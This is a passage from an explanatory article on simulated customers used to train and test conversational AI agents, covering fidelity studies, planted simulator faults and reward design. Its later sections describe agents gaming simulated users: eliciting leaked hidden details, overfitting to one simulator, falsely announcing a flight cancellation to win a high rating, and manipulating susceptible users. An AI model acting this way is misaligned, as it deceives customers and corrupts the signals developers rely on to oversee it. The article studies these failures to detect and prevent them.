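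The researchers then removed cues about identity and mood from the instructions and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant attempted four of 18 retail tasks. To choose the 18, the researchers ran GPT-4o against a GPT-4o customer five times on every task, then took three tasks at each success count from zero to five. This selection fixes the simulated success rate at 50%, so that rate can't be compared with the 67% to 76% above.

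With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, slightly less than its 50% success rate with simulated customers. The differences were larger when tasks were grouped by simulated success rate. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on tasks where it had always failed in simulation, but with only 39.0% on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between simulated and real success rates across these groups, was 15.1 points.

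Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five runs are too few to measure a task's difficulty. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of completing a task, it will fail all five runs about a third of the time, and the task then counts as impossible. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging each task's difficulty over all their simulators.

The comparison between groups of people doesn't depend on the simulator. The American participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English.

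| Participants | Agent's success | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| African American Vernacular English, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The 11-point difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was 19 points among people aged 55 and over, though only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part, compared with about 40 people in the other groups. The differences between countries were not significant. A common failure was taking the right action with the wrong details,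 such as exchanging the correct item for the wrong variant. This happened in 39.0% of conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2% with speakers of Standard American English. The study doesn't establish which features of the conversations caused the difference. In training, a single simulated customer stands in for all these people, and it represents some of them worse than others.

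As in the 451-person study, the simulated customer was more polite than people. It used polite expressions in 39.2% of its messages, compared with 19.9% of theirs, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. Conversation length and words per message were similar, so excessive wordiness may depend on the model and the prompt.

### What role-playing participants can't show

Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with real ones, and judged who was at fault in each. With simulated customers, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of failures and the customer alone in 40.0%. With real customers, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. An agent trained on simulated customers would therefore encounter fewer of the misunderstandings that people introduce, and a larger share of its failures would come from its own mistakes.

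But many of these "customer" failures may exist only because of the script. If a participant misreads the instruction and asks for the blue kettle instead of the black one, the final database is wrong and the agent fails. A real customer who asks for a blue kettle usually wants one. The human success rates in both studies may therefore be too low, and the simulators' advantage exaggerated. There is also a bias in the other direction, because participants have nothing at stake, and a real customer who has waited two weeks for a refund is likely to be less patient. The studies can't show which effect is larger.

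The studies also cover a narrow range of people, tasks and agents. Nearly all participants came from crowd-work platforms, where people are used to reading instructions and completing tasks on a screen. In the 451-person study, 89% reported English as their main language. The tasks cover one fictional shop and one fictional airline, and *Lost in Simulation* used only the shop. Each study used a single agent for its conversations with people. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the ranking of five simulators largely held, but they collected no new conversations with people. Neither study covers telephone calls, technical support or complaints that take several days to resolve.

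### A deliberately bad agent

Instead of giving people a script, *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) asked 897 paid participants to look for clothes and shoes as if shopping for themselves, and collected 4,146 conversations. Participants didn't know that there were two agents. About 80% of the tasks went to a helpful agent. The rest went to an unhelpful one, which had a worse product search and was instructed to be confusing, misread keywords and dwell on irrelevant trivia. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn. Average frustration was 0.06 with the helpful agent and 0.16 with the unhelpful one, while average satisfaction was 0.38 and 0.23.

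This design allows Meshi and colleagues to run a test that ordinary comparisons don't include, which they call counterfactual validation. They build a simulator only from conversations with the good agent, have it talk to the bad agent, and check whether the simulator's behaviour shifts as people's did. The test matters because training changes the agent, so a simulated customer will meet behaviour that was absent from the conversations it learned from. An agent early in training may also be much worse than any product that real people have used.

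One study compared three simulators based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only a prompt, which advised it to quit if it became too annoyed. The second also received the three most similar real conversations as examples at each turn. The third was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the real conversations. With an unhelpful agent, the second and third expressed more frustration, asked more clarifying questions and accepted fewer recommendations, as people had. The prompted simulator mostly stayed polite and patient, according to a Google Research post about the study (Meshi and Goldman, 2026). An agent trained with it would receive little penalty for being unhelpful.

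A language model labelled the emotions in these conversations, and on real conversations it exaggerated the difference between the two agents, so the size of the shifts is less certain than their direction. There was also only one kind of bad agent, so the result doesn't show how the simulators would react to one that was, say, repetitive or overly formal.

In a different test, Meshi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell human conversations from those of all three simulators, and it was right 99% of the time. On a scale where 1 means certainly human, the simulated conversations averaged 0.004. Separate groups of human participants were statistically indistinguishable on the behavioural measures, so variation among people alone doesn't explain the result. Even a crude classifier that looked only at single words and pairs of words reached 92%. Much of the difference therefore lies in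 word choice, which may matter little to an agent that has to find the right shoes. The fine-tuned simulator was as easy to detect as the others, but it still reacted to bad service in roughly the right way. For training agents, a realistic reaction is probably more useful than being hard to detect, but the researchers did not train any agents to test this.

### Testing the tests with planted faults

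To test whether the many scores for simulators can detect a bad one, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) broke simulators on purpose in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. (They are not the group that ran the 451-person study.) They started from real sessions in which people worked with agents to make things such as web apps, games and documents. For each session, they ran a normal simulated user and a faulty one with the same agent, then checked whether the faulty one reliably scored lower.

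They planted ten faults. The simulated user could:

- favour one particular agent, or remain dissatisfied whatever the agent did;
- approve broken work, stop too early, or reveal every requirement at the start;
- pursue a different goal, drop the original user's constraints, take on another writing style, switch language, or debug the agent's code for it.

The researchers adapted four existing sets of measures to these sessions. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, VISTA detected five, and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index detected none. None of the four detected favouritism towards one agent. The index's failure to detect any faults should lower confidence in it, but doesn't invalidate the 451-person study. The index was built for customer-service conversations, and the test left out its ECE and rating components, one of which might have detected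 a user who approves everything.

Some scores rose when the simulator got worse. For VISTA's best measure on the fault of approving broken work, a group of normal simulated users outscored a group of faulty ones only about 1% of the time, presumably because a user who approves everything seldom contradicts its profile. This fault would be especially harmful in training if the user's approval counted towards the reward. It also occurs when nobody has deliberately introduced it. In one ordinary run, a simulated user asked for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered two image files, and another delivered only text prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

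Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose a set of measures that detected all ten faults. The measures check whether simulated users rank agents as real users do, whether they behave like real users as a group, and whether each one keeps to the goal, constraints and manner of the person it represents. The result deserves some caution because the researchers designed the set after seeing where other measures failed, and they counted a fault as detected if any one measure in the set caught it. Some detections were also weak. When the simulated user stopped too early, the group measures missed the fault, because normal simulated users talk for longer than people and cutting them short made the group look more realistic. The measure that caught it gave the normal user the better score in only 56% of pairs, with ties counting as half.

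They then used these measures to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 with a profile of the original user came first, scoring 70 out of 100. MIMESIS-9B, which had matched people's success rates so well on τ-bench, came last with 51. It scored 82 for group behaviour but 61 for fidelity to individual users and 27 for ranking the agents. The comparison was not quite even, because MIMESIS-9B received only a goal and the agent's messages, while the profile-based simulators could also inspect the files the agent had produced.

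## How does an agent learn to exploit a simulated user?

An agent exploits a simulator when it learns behaviour that earns reward only because of a flaw or regularity in the simulation. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because training reinforces messages that score well with a simulated customer even when they do so for reasons that would not apply to a person.

### From a lucky phrase to a habit

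Suppose the customer who wants to cancel a flight because of illness has two trips booked. The simulated customer's hidden instruction contains the right reservation number and the reason. The agent chooses its words partly at random, so eight attempts begin in different ways. (The numbers here are invented.) In six attempts, the agent asks ordinary questions about which trip to cancel and why. Three of these succeed, and in the other three the agent cancels the wrong trip or gives up before it learns about the illness. In the remaining two attempts, the agent happens to write, "Please restate your full request with every detail you have." A real customer might find this puzzling and leave something out, but the simulated customer copies every detail from its instruction into its reply, so both attempts succeed.

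Five attempts score 1 and three score 0, so the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. GRPO assigns each success an advantage of +0.77 and each failure an advantage of −1.29.

| How the agent begins | Attempts | Successes | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 6 | 3 | −0.26 |
| Request to restate everything | 2 | 2 | +0.77 |

Careful questioning gets the same reward as using the phrase when it succeeds, but it fails more often. Its average advantage is therefore negative, so training discourages it even though it works half the time.

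The penalty for a failed careful attempt grows as more attempts use the phrase. If seven of eight attempts later use it and succeed, and the one careful attempt fails, the careful attempt receives an advantage of −2.65. Once all eight use the phrase and succeed, every advantage is zero, so nothing in the group favours a return to asking questions. *RAGEN* (2025) reports a similar narrowing in agents trained on multi-step tasks such as the puzzle game Sokoban. The agents' reasoning was varied at first but ended up in repetitive templates.

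Some reward schemes probably add to the pressure. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, trained agents in several simulated settings and got their best results with a score that discounts later rewards:

R = Σ γ^(j−1) r_j

where r_j is the reward on turn j and γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.8, success on the second turn is worth 0.8 and success on the sixth only 0.33. The discount has a sensible purpose, since people dislike long interrogations. With a simulated customer who will recite everything on request, however, it also pays the agent extra for making the request early.

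Exploitation can be hard to tell from good technique. For example, asking for the reservation number and the reason in one message is efficient with people too. The only way to tell them apart is to test the same behaviour on real customers or, more easily, in a cross-simulator test, which pairs the agent with a simulator it did not train with.

### What different flaws leave untrained

In the example above, the simulated user reveals information too early, so the agent gets no practice in noticing what it doesn't know and asking for it. This also happens without any special phrase, as when GPT-4o volunteered details in the air purifier conversation.

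Agreeing to whatever the agent proposes has a less obvious effect. If the agent offers to cancel the wrong trip and the simulated customer says yes, the end-state check still gives a score of 0. But when the guess is right, the agent earns full reward without having established what the customer wanted. The airline's rules also require confirmation before a cancellation, and a customer who always says yes turns this into a formality. The agent then gets little practice at explaining a proposal clearly enough for someone to object, or at recovering when they do. When the reward depends on the user's decision, as in sales or persuasion, agreement is worth even more. (An agent can also learn to exploit a simulated user's ratings, which is a separate problem.)

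A simulated customer may also be predictable in its wording, even if it reveals nothing improper. If it nearly always confirms with "Yes, please proceed", the agent can learn to wait for those words rather than to interpret a person who writes "ok fine" or answers a different question. *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) traces poor generalisation to this predictability, which it calls simulator collapse. A language model playing the user mostly gives a few typical replies, and the agent learns narrow strategies that suit them but transfer poorly to other simulators and to real users. Predictability also makes the other two flaws easier to exploit, because a phrase that draws out the details every time earns more reward than one that works occasionally.

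### The LOGIGEN temperature experiment

Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest controlled evidence in *LOGIGEN*, where they varied how predictable the simulated customer was. Their system generates service tasks with databases, rules and an end-state check. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of these tasks by reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning it first. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training runs, at a temperature of 0.1 in one and 1.0 in the other.

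Temperature controls how often a language model departs from its most likely next token. The probability of token i is proportional to exp(z_i / T), where z_i is the model's score for that token and T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at T = 1.0, the first rises to about 98% at T = 0.1. The low-temperature customer therefore gives nearly the same reply whenever the agent says the same thing.

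The agent trained with this customer earned higher rewards, and its rewards rose faster. Zeng and colleagues then tested both agents on τ²-bench at successive points in training, once with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer and once with GPT-4.1.

| Customer in training | Reward during training | Tested with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tested with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | Higher, and faster to rise | High and stable | Rises, then falls; in retail, a sharp decline after about step 600–700 |
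| Temperature 1.0 | Lower | No decline reported | Stable or improving, and eventually better than the other agent |

This is good evidence of overfitting to one simulator. If training had simply damaged the agent, its results with DeepSeek-V3.2 should have fallen as well. A developer who looked only at the training reward and the tests with the training simulator would have chosen the wrong agent. Warning signs like those *RAGEN* recommends, such as instability in the spread of rewards, might not have helped, because they are meant to predict a fall in training reward, and the training reward did not fall here.

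The higher training reward is weaker evidence by itself, because a predictable customer may also make fewer mistakes, which would raise an honest agent's score. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to phrase its questions to draw favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2, but they don't identify any such phrases. The agent may instead have adapted to the model's wording without extracting hints. The results are curves from one comparison, so it is unclear how large the decline was or whether it would recur in a repeated run. No people took part, and a drop with GPT-4.1, another language model, doesn't show how the agent would do with human customers.

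Some of the main gain reported in *LOGIGEN* could come from familiarity with the simulated customer. Training raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on τ²-bench from 40.7% to 79.5%, close to the 80.0% listed for GPT-5. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both the training and the test, whereas GPT-5 was tested with GPT-4.1 as the customer. Familiarity with DeepSeek-V3.2 probably doesn't explain most of the gain, because the main training used a temperature of 1.0, and in the experiment, performance at that setting held up when GPT-4.1 played the customer.

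### Leaks in training logs

It is hard to find published examples of an agent discovering a phrase that makes a simulated user reveal its instructions. Qian and colleagues report that agents trained with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally did better in tests with GPT-4o than agents trained with Qwen3-32B in that role. They think this is probably because the training and test simulators matched. The result is consistent with agents overfitting to the simulator they trained with, but GPT-4o may just have been the better simulator.

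The most detailed logs come from *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent supervises another agent's training and adjusts the simulated user along the way. In ColBench, one of the paper's benchmarks, the trained agent must write a Python function from an incomplete description. The simulated user can see a reference solution that is hidden from the agent, and is supposed to reveal facts about it only gradually.

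In one intervention, the supervisor raised the number of facts per reply from one to three. The simulated user then gave 837-character replies that disclosed the reference solution. In another, the supervisor made the user volunteer facts twice as often. The agent succeeded more often, but its question rate fell from 40% to 26%. Cai and colleagues concluded that the higher success rate masked the drop in questioning, and the supervisor reversed both changes.

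In the second case, a leak made questions less necessary, and the agent asked fewer of them. The leak came from a setting, so the case doesn't show an agent finding a weakness for itself. It is also a single observation from a programming run in which several things changed. Still, it supports the easy precaution of tracking how often the agent asks questions alongside its success rate.

### Keeping information from the simulator

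*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the simulated user from leaking its preferences to the agent by never giving it any. The benchmark tests agents that order deliveries, book restaurants and arrange travel for 56 invented users, whose tastes the agent must infer from past conversations and purchases. GPT-4.1 plays the user without seeing those tastes. It works from a fixed list of requests, and its prompt tells it to answer questions about preferences with phrases such as "whatever" or "you decide".

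Developers script the missing fact for tasks that the agent can't solve without asking the user. In one task, the user drinks strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee later in the day, and asks for a coffee for a meeting on the 26th. The right order depends on when the meeting is. If the agent asks, the simulated user gives the scripted answer that it is in the afternoon.

This control also makes the simulated user prone to agree with the agent. Because the user isn't told its own tastes, it can't object when the agent ignores them, and it is instructed to accept any recommendation that meets the explicit conditions of the request and disregard the rest. Chen and colleagues compensate by using GPT-4.1 a second time, as an evaluator that grades the agent's choices against a list of criteria. That works for a benchmark, but an agent trained with this user would seldom receive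 an objection based on taste. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that constructed preferences and histories may miss some of the diversity of real behaviour.

In the flight example, the customer has to know the reservation number, so a developer can only control when the customer reveals it. One way is to keep the facts in ordinary code and pass each one to the language model only after the agent asks for it. A request to restate everything would then produce very little. Qian and colleagues use a related method in a travel-planning task, where the simulated user classifies the agent's message and then uses that classification to write a reply. They acknowledge that such rules make the user less natural. The rules also depend on correct classification, and an agent could learn wordings that the simulated user misclassifies.

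Cai and colleagues tested a stricter version in which fixed rules choose every reply. On ColBench, an agent trained with this rule-based user succeeded on 17.7% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for a language-model user and 21.3% for an even mixture of the two. These differences are small relative to the variation between repeated tests, so they give no clear reason to prefer any of the three. The result does suggest that tightly controlling the simulated user's replies is not enough to produce a better agent.

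A simulated user can also volunteer less information than people do. In a guessing game that Qian and colleagues tried with human participants, GPT-4o typically answered "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", whereas people treated the game as cooperative and offered hints. Customers often volunteer information too, so if a simulated customer gives its reservation number only when asked directly, the agent may learn to ask for details that a real customer has already supplied.

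### Varying the simulated customer

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to make a simulated customer less predictable, and it requires no second model. But a customer that samples less likely words may contradict its instruction or omit the reservation number, causing a competent agent to fail. In *LOGIGEN*, training rewards were lower at a temperature of 1.0, though the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from such errors and how much from fewer opportunities to exploit the simulator.

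Yu and colleagues use Verbalized Sampling, in which the model playing the user lists possible replies with their probabilities and the software samples one. This varies what the simulated user says, whereas temperature mostly changes how closely the model keeps to its most likely wording. The method raised the agent's success with simulators not used in training by up to 9% over ordinary training with one simulator. Training the agent together with several simulators that also learn raised the gain to 14%.

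Developers can also assign different language models to play the customer in different episodes. This requires more computing and makes results harder to interpret, because a change in the agent's score may come from a change in the mix of customers. Using several models helps keep the agent from exploiting habits peculiar to one, but most general assistants tend to answer fully and go along with requests. If a request to restate everything works on all of them, training with five models will reinforce the tactic much as training with one does, and a cross-simulator test with a sixth will not reveal the problem.

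### Detecting leaks

A leak detector compares the simulated customer's reply with the customer's hidden instruction and flags facts that the agent had not asked for. Exact matching takes little compute and catches a copied reservation number, but it misses a paraphrase of the reason for cancelling. A language model can recognise the paraphrase, but it requires another model call on every turn and makes some errors of its own. Neither method can flag a reply just because it contains a lot of information, since many real customers put everything in their first message.

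Such checks can easily go wrong, as the controls in *EAU* did. One filter blocked facts about the form of the solution (8% of the facts), but the leak involved facts about what the function should return (18%). A limit on the number of revelations did not count repeats. Another rule required the agent to ask a minimum number of questions, but the program ignored any turn in which the agent both asked and answered one, so 41% of episodes deadlocked until the counter was fixed.

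Developers must also decide what to do when a detector finds a leak. Setting the reward to 0 discourages phrases that cause leaks, but it also penalizes the agent when the simulator leaks information unprompted. Regenerating the simulator's reply before the agent sees it avoids this penalty and keeps the agent from benefiting from the phrase. However, training will still reinforce leaks that the detector misses.

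## Can a simulated user grade the conversation it took part in?

τ-bench gives its simulated customer no say in the score. This works for a cancelled flight, but no database records whether an agent comforted someone or argued well. For such tasks, developers either turn the simulated user's own reaction into the reward or have something else grade the conversation. Bernard and Balog (2025), in *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, draw the same line for systems that recommend things in conversation. The more complex the simulated user, the more elaborate the reward tends to be. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a progression from a single task-success signal to dedicated reward models.

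| Design | What the grader knows | When it scores | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration that the task is done | The user's goal and the messages | Once, at the end | A yes |
| Satisfaction rating | The user's goal and the messages | Once, at the end | A high rating |
| Running opinion or emotion | The user's character, goal and the messages | After every reply | A better final state, or each improvement |
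| Separate judge | The messages and sometimes a hidden goal or reference answer | After each reply or after the conversation | Whatever the judge's instructions list |

A declaration or a final rating gives one number per conversation, so GRPO can use it unchanged. Turn-by-turn scores must first be combined or assigned to particular replies.

### The user's reaction as the reward

In PersuadeGym, one of the training settings built by Qian and colleagues, the simulated user strongly agrees with a controversial statement and the agent argues against it. After each argument, a single model call generates the user's private thoughts, its reply and its new stance on a seven-step scale. The reward is the number of steps moved towards disagreement, divided by six, so a move from "agree" to "neutral" gives 0.33. There is no penalty when the user moves back towards agreement. On this description,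 if the user returns to "agree" and then becomes neutral again, the agent is rewarded twice for the same progress. A puzzle setting in the same collection avoids this by rewarding only improvements on the agent's best answer so far.

It is unclear how well these scores measure the quality of an agent's arguments. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest average of any model across all eight settings, but it scored 0.53 when GPT-4o played the user in the tests. That matched the best of the trained eight-billion-parameter agents and beat GPT-4o, which scored 0.38. The score may depend largely on what happens to persuade GPT-4o, though there were only 42 test cases.

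*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) rewards an agent for making a simulated user feel better. The user has a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After each of the agent's replies, the model playing the user reasons about how the reply made it feel, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and then answers. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score reaches zero or after ten turns. The reward is the final score divided by 100. The paper calls this reward "verifiable" because each change in the score follows from written reasoning about the persona and the conversation, but nothing outside the model confirms that the score is right.

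Training on 500 scenarios raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on an emotional-support benchmark from 13.3 to 79.2, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 82.4. However, DeepSeek-V3 played the user in both training and testing by default. On casual conversation, which the training scenarios did not cover, the Qwen model also improved, from 37.8 to 62.1, but remained well behind Gemini's 83.3.

The agent also began to praise the user and express empathy much more often, while advice remained rare. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. The same pattern would appear if DeepSeek-V3 simply gave higher scores to praise, and DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the agent's strategies. The researchers checked whether the agent was earning reward by writing longer replies, but the token counts did not support that explanation. They also cite evidence that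 the emotion score correlates with an established questionnaire about relationships. This correlation supports the score, but a score can track empathy in ordinary conversations and stop doing so once an agent is trained to raise it.

### Handing the grading to a separate judge

Another setting by Qian and colleagues, IntentionGym, separates the user from the grader. The user makes a vague request, and the agent has to find out what is missing. One model call writes the user's answers without seeing the list of missing details. A second call has the list and marks the details that each of the agent's questions addresses. An important detail earns 1.0, a medium one 0.7 and a minor one 0.4, with a deduction of 0.2 for each extra detail covered by the same question. The simulated user can't leak the list because it doesn't have it, and the deduction discourages questions that ask for everything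 at once. But the judge scores only the agent's questions, so an agent could score well and still ignore the answers. Qian and colleagues used IntentionGym only for testing, so their results don't show whether training would produce such an agent.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by what happens after it. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation with the agent for a few turns. The reply's score is the average, over several such continuations, of

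R = R_ext − min(λ × tokens, 1) + R_LLM

where R_ext compares the resulting document, code or answer with a reference, the middle term penalises the amount of text the user has to read and write, and λ sets how severe that penalty is. R_LLM is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of qualities such as engagement. The simulated user is never asked for an opinion. A question about the tone of an article adds nothing to the article immediately, but it can score well because the later turns go better. Training uses the average either directly as a reward or to choose pairs of better and worse replies for the agent to learn from.

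On document editing, training raised the judge's interactivity rating from 46 to 92 out of 100. Word overlap with the target document rose only from 32.2 to 36.8, and prompting the untrained model to ask questions had already brought it to 35.0. The large gain in the rating could be a real improvement that overlap doesn't capture, or it could reflect the judge's preferences. A test in which 201 people wrote documents with different assistants supports the first explanation, at least in part. The trained assistant increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time spent by 10.4%. Because the reward also included a reference check and a length penalty, the result doesn't show that a judge's rating would have been enough on its own.

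In role-plays such as negotiations, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, use hindsight to work out which messages mattered. An evaluator that knows the agent's private goal gives the finished conversation a score G. GPT-4o then rereads the whole conversation and gives each of the agent's messages a contribution A between 0 and 1. The message's reward is

r_t = G × A_t

If A is 0.8, the message gets 7.2 in a conversation that scored 9 and 2.4 in one that scored 3. The full method repeats this for seven qualities, including the relationship between the speakers, and takes a weighted average. These scores rely on hindsight, which isn't available during training, so the researchers train a reward model to predict them from the conversation up to that point, and GRPO uses the predictions. The trained agent averaged 8.31 on the benchmark's own measure of goal achievement, and 7.17 on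 the hard tasks.

Contribution scores from different model families correlate at above 0.7, but models can agree because they share the same preferences. To suit customer service, the method would also have to give the judge the customer's goal and the service rules. Yu and colleagues point out that a misleading claim can help an agent win a negotiation, and a judge given only the agent's goal may reward one. Scoring agents on following social rules, one of the seven qualities, may offset this.

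### What the user can't see

Suppose the agent in the flight example writes that it has cancelled the trip and that the refund will arrive within seven days, but never calls cancel_reservation. The simulated customer sees only the messages and has no reason to doubt this one, so it declares the task done and gives a high rating. A real customer would probably do the same, and would find out only when the refund failed to arrive. Making the simulated customer more realistic wouldn't help, because the customer gives the rating before the refund is due and can't see whether the agent cancelled the trip.

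A simulated user can also grade the agent too favourably because both are often assistant models, and a language-model judge tends to favour output that resembles its own. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, who planted faults in simulated users to test evaluation methods, list this self-preference among the known problems with such judges. In training, a judge with this bias would reward the agent for sounding like the judge, whether or not customers like that manner.

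The agent also writes part of what the grader reads. An agent might learn to end every conversation with a warm summary of what it has achieved. If the summary raises the rating a little, GRPO will reinforce it, even when the service was no better. A separate judge that reads the same transcript can be influenced in the same way, but developers can at least instruct it to ignore the agent's claims about itself, whereas a simulated customer has to accept those claims to play its part.

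### How people's ratings differ from a model's

In the study in which 451 people played the customer, participants answered survey questions after each conversation about whether the agent had completed the task, how efficient it was, whether it asked too many questions and how much effort those questions took to answer. They also judged how human-like the agent seemed, how smoothly the conversation went, how good the agent was overall and whether they would use it again. Zhou and colleagues had language models rate the same conversations, so strictly this tested the models as outside readers, not as participants.

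They examined GPT-5.1 most closely because its accuracy as a rater was near the average. It rated human-likeness 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-option question, a difference of more than half the scale. It also rated willingness to reuse the agent 0.83 points higher on a five-option question, and overall performance higher by 18% of the scale. It was slightly stricter than people on task completion, rating it 0.15 points lower.

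Across all 31 models, the average error ranged from 22% to 38% of the rating scale. Claude 3 Haiku had the smallest error, but its communication style as a simulated customer was the least human-like of any model. The best model for playing the customer is therefore not necessarily the best for grading, which is a reason to use different models for the two jobs.

Generosity alone would do no harm in GRPO, because the advantage compares each attempt with its group. If a grader adds the same amount b to every rating, the group's mean also rises by b and every advantage stays the same. Generosity does harm when ratings bunch at the top of the scale, so that good and mediocre attempts look equal, or when the grader is more generous to some attempts than others, such as wordier ones. An average error can't show whether either happens. For training, the model needs to rank several attempts at the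 same task as people would, and the survey was not designed to test whether it does.

### When the customer and the database disagree

Zhou and colleagues also compared people's verdicts with τ-bench's reward, which depends mainly on the final state of the database. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with reward 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with reward 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. The agent earned reward 1 in 63.6% of the 495 conversations, so these percentages correspond to roughly 127 and 104 conversations. The customer's verdict therefore differed from the reward in nearly half of all cases. If anything, people were slightly more likely to call a conversation successful when its reward was 0. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and the other qualities were nearly the same for both rewards.

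These figures look like a verdict against the check, but each kind of disagreement has several possible causes.

| Reward | Person's verdict | What may have happened | Which grader it counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Successful | The agent changed the wrong thing, or nothing, and the customer didn't notice | The customer |
| 0 | Successful | The agent solved the problem in a way the reference solution doesn't allow for | The check |
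| 0 | Successful | The participant misread the script and got what they asked for | Neither: the participant changed the task |
| 1 | Unsuccessful | The agent correctly refused a request that the rules forbid | The customer, if the verdict were used as a reward |
| 1 | Unsuccessful or partly successful | The agent made the right change but left out help the customer wanted | The check |

Refusals show why neither grader is sufficient. The survey had a separate answer for conversations in which the rules kept the agent from completing the task and the agent explained this clearly. Of the conversations people put in this category, 81% had reward 1, so the check generally credited these refusals. But it gave them the same score as completed requests, and a customer grading by satisfaction might have marked them down. In the other 19%, the agent may have persuaded the customer to accept a refusal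 that the rules did not require. If the 33% above includes correct refusals, those cases aren't really disagreements about whether the agent did its job.

The study can't establish how many conversations belong in each row. Participants could see traces of the agent's tool calls, so they had a better chance than ordinary customers of noticing a false claim, but they could not see the final database that the check expected. Known errors in τ-bench's tasks may also explain some of the disagreements. To find the cause of each disagreement, someone would have to read the disputed conversations alongside the database changes. The evidence does show that the check would reveal almost nothing about how the service felt, even if all its verdicts about the database were correct.

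### Gaming a grader that stays outside the conversation

Williams and colleagues reported in 2024 that agents trained on simulated users' feedback learned to manipulate the users who were susceptible. If few users are susceptible, most conversations will look normal, and a developer who reads a random sample could easily miss the problem.

Even a grader that takes no part in the conversation and has learned from experts can give rising scores to an agent that is getting worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) tested a reward model for mental-health counselling that had learned from clinical psychologists' judgements about which of two replies was better. In most of the experiments, the agent, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, wrote a single reply to a recorded conversation. The reward model's score rose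 throughout training, but the agent's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark of counselling conversations, rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by step 200. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. MindEval's rating of whether replies are natural and not formulaic fell the most, from 3.29 at the agent's best checkpoint to 2.52 near the end.

The researchers then added a simulated patient, played by DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, which wrote messages but did no grading. The agent gave up to four replies per conversation. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average became the reward. Although the reward model could now detect when the agent repeated itself, the reward kept rising while the MindEval score rose and then fell, as before. The agent again learned to stack several questions in one reply and to offer the patient a choice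 of options. Taking the grading away from the simulated user therefore isn't enough to prevent gaming.

MindEval also uses a language model as its judge, so these results don't show how patients or psychologists would have rated the final agent. However, the decline doesn't depend on one judge, because the score in the single-reply experiment also fell with Kimi K3 as the judge, from 3.85 to 3.54. The behaviour can also be measured without a judge, by counting the replies that begin with "Okay".

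### Making the grade harder to game

A judge given the user's hidden goal can detect that the agent missed a refund or rebooked the wrong trip, even if the simulated customer didn't object. To check whether a cancellation went through, it also needs the tool calls and their results. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues gave their normal simulated users the text of the agent's files and summaries of tool errors, and instructed them to accept work only when the evidence supported it. It is safer to give such evidence to a separate judge, because a simulated customer with access to the database may mention facts that no real customer would know.

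When a database check is available, developers can combine it with the customer's rating, but averaging the two can reward a false claim of success. Suppose all four attempts to cancel the flight fail (the numbers are invented). In three, the agent admits that it couldn't find the booking, and the customer gives a rating of 0.2. In the fourth, it falsely announces that the trip is cancelled and gets a rating of 1. If the reward is the average of the check and the rating, the honest attempts earn 0.1 and the false one 0.5. GRPO then gives the false announcement an advantage of +1.73, the same as it would give a single real success among four attempts. If the reward is the product of the check and the rating, all four attempts earn 0, so the false announcement gets no advantage.

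Multiplication also lets the rating distinguish among successful attempts. A careful cancellation rated 0.9 earns more than one rated 0.5 for not waiting for confirmation, though both pass the check. The formula in *CollabLLM* adds its terms, so an engaging conversation can earn some reward even if the final answer is wrong. But multiplication makes training depend entirely on the check. If some of the 127 or so conversations that people accepted and τ-bench rejected were valid solutions, they would earn no reward, no matter how highly they were rated.

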